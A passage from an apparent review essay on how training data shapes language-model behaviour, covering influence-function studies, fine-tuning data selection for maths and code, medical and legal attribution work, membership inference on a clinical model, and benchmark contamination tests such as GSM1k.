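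Influence was spread unevenly over many training sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query, but 1% of several million sequences is still tens of thousands. In the eight queries plotted for the largest model, no sequence had a score above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. A score of 1 means that another copy of the sequence would make the whole response about 2.7 times as probable. Grosse and colleagues conclude that these responses came from many texts together. For all six famous quotations they tried, however, the top sequences contained the quotation itself, so the method can detect at least obvious copying.

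The influential training texts became more abstract as the models grew. One query was a school arithmetic problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. For the smallest model, an influential text was a legal dispute about the clips that secure an elevator car. For the largest, the top texts included a trigonometry solution and a calculation of how many friends people have on average. Another query was a binary search program with its variable names replaced by single letters. An influential text for the smallest model repeated the letters A, B and C, while one of the top texts for the largest was a binary search in Java. The researchers chose some of these examples because they were interesting (the Java program ranked third), but they report the same trend across many queries.

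A small experiment on translation comes closest to testing robustness. The researchers took the ten English sequences with the most influence on a query and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the same query. This influence was almost absent in the smallest model and grew with model size. Larger models therefore seem to draw on the same training text even when the form of the question changes, as robustness to rewording would require. However, the experiment covered only two queries and did not check whether the models' answers stayed correct.

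Word order affected a training text's influence much more than wording did. To test this on a fact that no model could know, Grosse and colleagues invented the sentence "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" and scored variations on it as if they were training texts. Rewording the sentence preserved its influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, the influence dropped sharply, and what remained did not depend on the rest of the sentence. Influence on a query that asked for Mandarin fell in a similar way when translated passages put the Mandarin before the English.

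If medical text behaves the same way, a textbook entry that names a disease and then lists its signs may do little to help a model answer an exam question that lists the signs and asks for the disease. However, influence functions describe only the model's sensitivity near its final parameters, and Grosse and colleagues point out that the full course of training might still teach a model to generalise across word order.

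### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used EK-FAC to investigate whether models retrieve solutions to mathematics problems or apply a procedure. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and scored 5 million pretraining documents containing about 2.5 billion tokens. They used 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. For each model, they included only types of problem that it solved at least 80% of the time.

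The smaller model's 500 most influential documents included the answer for 55% of the factual questions, and the larger model's for 30%. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which may explain the lower figure. For reasoning questions, the top 500 documents contained the answer only twice for the smaller model, both times as steps spread across separate documents, and never for the larger one. However, a keyword search of the sample found steps of the answer in documents outside the top 500 for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

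The documents that ranked highest for influence on reasoning often showed how to do the calculation. Code or formulas for computing a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document's influence on one question also tended to predict its influence on another question of the same type with different numbers. Relative to the amount of information in the response, individual documents had less influence on reasoning than on factual answers.

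Sindlinger and colleagues object that earlier studies of pretraining data, including the one by Ruis and colleagues, did not isolate the property they were trying to trace. A document can score highly because it shares some other feature with the question. Ruis and colleagues partly address this with control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning, for which the correlations mostly disappeared. They also found that some of the correlation came from how the solutions were formatted.

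A model that has learned a procedure should be able to apply it to new numbers, so these results are consistent with robust reasoning. In the larger model, the correlations were strongest for slopes, which it also solved more reliably than linear equations. This hints at a direct link, but two tasks are too few to establish one. The study also did not reword the questions or add irrelevant details. Documents that show a procedure might rank just as highly for a model that has learned the procedure but still makes mistakes when irrelevant details are added.

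Another limitation is that, if reasoning depends on rare documents, a sample of 5 million documents may contain none of them. If a sample covers 1% of a corpus and 20 documents in the corpus contain a particular worked solution, the chance that the sample includes none of the 20 is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. Ruis and colleagues think it unlikely that rare documents explain their results, because the top documents were clearly relevant and simple sums with small numbers are common. Their argument is persuasive for arithmetic but less so for resistance to misleading cues, where Tu and colleagues found that a small minority of counterexamples can matter a great deal.

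The study includes one retraining check, on fine-tuning data. The researchers removed the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest for a 7-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned it again. Its accuracy on reasoning and reading comprehension fell significantly more than when they removed random documents or documents chosen by gradient similarity. This supports using EK-FAC scores to study accuracy, but it does not confirm how the pretraining documents affected the model.

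The results are also an uncertain guide to choosing data. Code was overrepresented both among the documents that most supported the reasoning answers and among those that most opposed them, so adding code could help or harm, depending on which code a developer adds.

### Fine-tuning data for mathematics and code

In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) also changed the fine-tuning data based on their influence scores. They measured performance by the average log-probability of the correct answers to 100 problems the model had already solved. In a first experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, mathematics examples helped with programming and vice versa, although examples from the same field generally scored highest.

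They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 17,000 problems with long worked solutions from the DeepSeek-R1 model. Difficult mathematics problems had more influence than easy ones on both mathematics and programming, whereas easy programming problems helped programming most. So the researchers replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard programming problems with easy ones, keeping the dataset the same size. They made the opposite change for comparison. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained models. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition, MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

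| Model and data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original data | 10.0% | 6.7% | 77.2% | 33.8% |
| 7B, change suggested by the scores | 20.0% | 16.7% | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| 7B, opposite change | 13.0% | 10.0% | 76.4% | 30.0% |
| 14B, original data | 20.0% | 13.3% | 84.4% | 45.3% |
| 14B, change suggested by the scores | 23.0% | 23.3% | 84.4% | 45.5% |
| 14B, opposite change | 20.0% | 23.3% | 83.0% | 43.8% |

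The suggested change never lowered a score, but the evidence is weaker than the doubled AIME result suggests. AIME has 30 problems a year, so going from 10% to 20% means solving three more problems. The opposite change was expected to lower scores, and it did on MATH500 and LiveCodeBench, but on AIME it also beat the original data in three of the four comparisons and tied in the fourth. Kou and colleagues did not include a baseline that replaced a random set of problems with new ones, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from new material rather than from its difficulty.

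They also scored individual sentences $s$ by removing them from a training example $z$ and recalculating its influence:

$$\mathcal I_f(s)=\mathcal I_f(z)-\mathcal I_f(z\text{ without }s)$$

By this measure, both mathematics and programming benefited from passages in which a solution tries another approach after reaching the right answer. Some researchers consider these passages wasteful overthinking. When Kou and colleagues removed them all and retrained the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 73.8% on MATH500 and from 33.8% to 32.0% on LiveCodeBench. Without a test that removes the same amount of other text, it is unclear how much of the fall came from losing these passages in particular.

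Kou and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary problems, not robustness, but their sentence score would suit the clinical example. If $f$ is the loss on altered questions minus the loss on the originals, $\mathcal I_f(s)$ estimates how much an irrelevant remark $s$ in a training case history contributes to the model's tendency to be distracted. A negative score would suggest that the remark makes the model more robust. An investigator would still have to remove such remarks and retrain the model to check the estimate.

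### Medicine, law and finance

Studies of specialist tasks tend to measure either the role of training data or robustness, but not the connection between them. *Hippocrates* (2024), which presents an open framework for medical language models, applies influence functions to MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. To save computation, it scores only the 1,000 training questions that share the most distinctive words with the test questions. It illustrates the results with the most and least influential training questions for one test question. The calculation is therefore feasible for medical questions, but results for one test question cannot establish a general pattern.

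Researchers have also studied how to choose medical training data, as in *Perturbation-Based Data Selection for Medical Question Answering* (2026). Even if a selection method produces a more robust model, it does not show which examples made an existing model robust. The same limitation applies to Swayamdipta and colleagues' experiments with ambiguous examples.

Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, tested whether Llemr, a model that answers questions about hospital records, reveals which records were used to train it. They compared 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data with 10,000 from its evaluation data. The average loss was 1.962 on the training pairs and 2.216 on the evaluation pairs, and using loss to tell them apart gave an AUC of 0.539. At a false positive rate of 1%, this method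 correctly flagged 1.46% of the training pairs. Even with equal numbers of training and evaluation pairs, only about 59% of the flagged pairs would be from the training data.

The researchers then had ChatGPT reword the questions and answers, and the AUC was almost the same at 0.540. The model may have learned something about the content of the training pairs that did not depend on their wording. But the two groups may also have differed slightly from the start, since Nemecek and colleagues used the developers' existing split instead of assigning pairs at random. The result concerns the privacy of patients' records. A researcher could connect it to robustness by checking whether rewording raises the loss less for questions in the training data than for comparable new ones.

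Some medical robustness studies never examine the training data. *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, for example, tests the models only by asking them questions, as a patient would. It uses no gradients or output probabilities, so it cannot link the models' errors to training examples.

*Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) compares BERT models with different amounts of legal training on two legal datasets. Its attribution scores seem to describe how parts of the input text affect a prediction, not how training examples do. In ordinary BERT, correctly and incorrectly classified examples had clearly different average scores, but the difference was barely visible in one of the models trained only on legal text. This suggests that specialist training changes how a model uses its input, but the models are separate systems, so the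 comparison cannot identify the training texts responsible. Maini and colleagues' test on US court opinions showed that a model had trained on a collection, but it did not measure how the collection affected the model's legal answers.

One of Grosse and colleagues' queries offers limited evidence about finance. The models had to complete a sentence about how economists measure inflation, and the right answer was the Consumer Price Index. Even for the smallest model, the most influential texts often contained the answer. When the researchers counted only influence through the middle third of the largest model's layers, the most influential text discussed other economic indicators, such as consumer confidence and the trade deficit, without mentioning the index. Searching by middle-layer influence might therefore help find texts that share an idea with a financial question but not its key terms.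 But completing a well-known fact is much easier than analysing a company's accounts, and the researchers did not add misleading information to the query.

### Did the model see the test?

A model may also look robust because its training data included the test questions. Researchers call this problem benchmark contamination.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, looked for contamination in GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match its style and difficulty. When annotators tried to pick the one new problem out of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the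 year GSM8K came out, also did about equally well on both sets. If a model scores much lower on the new problems, a difference in difficulty is therefore unlikely to be the reason.

The worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k. Several families, including Microsoft's Phi and most Mistral models, did worse on them at nearly every size, while the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Even the affected models could solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of them, so memorisation explained only part of its success.

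Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the drop was related to a signal like the one used in membership inference. For each model, they calculated the average log-probability per character of the GSM8K test set. Models that found the test set more predictable tended to lose more on the new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.36 and a p-value of 0.03. (The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the correlation 0.6.)

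Some models did not fit the pattern:

- Two versions of Mixtral-8x22B had the lowest and highest log-probabilities of all, but similar drops.
- Math-Shepherd, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning, had one of the largest drops but a fairly low log-probability.
- The Llemma models had high log-probabilities and almost no drop. Their training data are public and contain a few GSM8K problems.

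A high log-probability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a large drop. A model trained on a lot of mathematics may find GSM8K predictable without having seen it. Subtracting the same model's log-probability on GSM1k would help correct for this, much as reference models correct for an example's difficulty in a membership test. Math-Shepherd is a different problem, because reinforcement learning can change how a model behaves on questions without making their text more probable. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model used to grade Math-Shepherd's solutions passed on information about correct reasoning. They also suggest that developers may collect training data similar to a benchmark, or release the version of a model that scores best on it.

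Contamination does not necessarily prevent a model from generalising. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and it seems unlikely that the company had kept the test questions out of only that model's training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore think it more likely that strong models learn to solve such problems generally, even if they have also seen the test.

In medicine, *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) tests for exposure more directly, by removing answer options from exam questions and checking whether a model can regenerate them. Models fine-tuned on standard medical benchmarks reproduced some of the missing options, and their accuracy also rose. The original PMC-LLaMA model memorised far more than other models fine-tuned on the same datasets, possibly because its developers had trained it for too long. Copying could also be extensive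 in models that had continued pretraining on medical text. For Meditron-70B, the rate of matches at least 30 tokens long exceeded 20% on a set of clinical guidelines. A model that regenerates a missing option has probably seen the question, but a model that fails to do so may have seen it too.

Contamination can bias a robustness measure in either direction. A model looks more robust than it is if it can still recall a memorised answer after the question is reworded. But if it recalls the answer only from the exact original wording, contamination raises its score on the original questions and not on the altered ones, so it looks less robust than it is.

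GSM1k does not test robustness to altered questions, but altering new questions would test it on material that is not in a model's training data. Suppose that an irrelevant remark lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 85% on published case histories, and from 75% to 60% on new ones of the same difficulty. The 15-point drop would then be a better guide than the 5-point drop to how the model handles new patients. The new questions would have to stay private. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, and models trained after its publication may have it in their training data.

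### What outsiders can check

Only the developers of the leading models could inspect the training sets, so Zhang and colleagues could not tell for certain whether the models had generalised despite being trained on GSM8K or whether the developers had removed it from the training data.

*Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* lists the training sources of four medical models and reports that OpenAI has not disclosed ChatGPT's. One of the four, GatorTron, was trained partly on clinical notes from the University of Florida's hospital system. An outsider can tell from this what kind of text the model was trained on, but would need access to the notes themselves to score the influence of each one.

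The influence studies of the largest models in this section, one by Anthropic and one led by researchers at Cohere, relied on private models and data. Ruis and colleagues published their questions, the models' answers and examples of the influential documents, and they report that their scores correlated at more than 0.99 with those from a public implementation of EK-FAC. That is good evidence that their calculation was correct, but outsiders cannot search the rest of the sample for documents that might support a different interpretation. Kou and colleagues used public fine-tuning data, which makes their work easier to repeat. However, their scores do not measure the influence of Qwen's pretraining data, so they cannot show whether the model had already learned some of the test problems.

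An outsider could assemble a set of plausible source documents and rank those instead, but some document will always rank first, even if the real source is missing. *DataDignity* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for finding the documents that support a model's response, warns that a high rank is evidence of support within the chosen collection but does not establish what caused the response. Schoenegger and Roth add that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever attribution method supports their preferred claim. The risk is greater if a developer publishes a ranking but keeps the model and data private, because nobody else can check whether another method would give a different result.

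Fully open models such as OLMo avoid these obstacles because anyone can search their training data, compute influence and retrain them. But an explanation of OLMo's robustness may not apply to a larger proprietary model. In Vishwanath and colleagues' tests, proprietary models resisted misleading medical remarks much better than open ones. The extra robustness could come from data or training methods that the open models lack.
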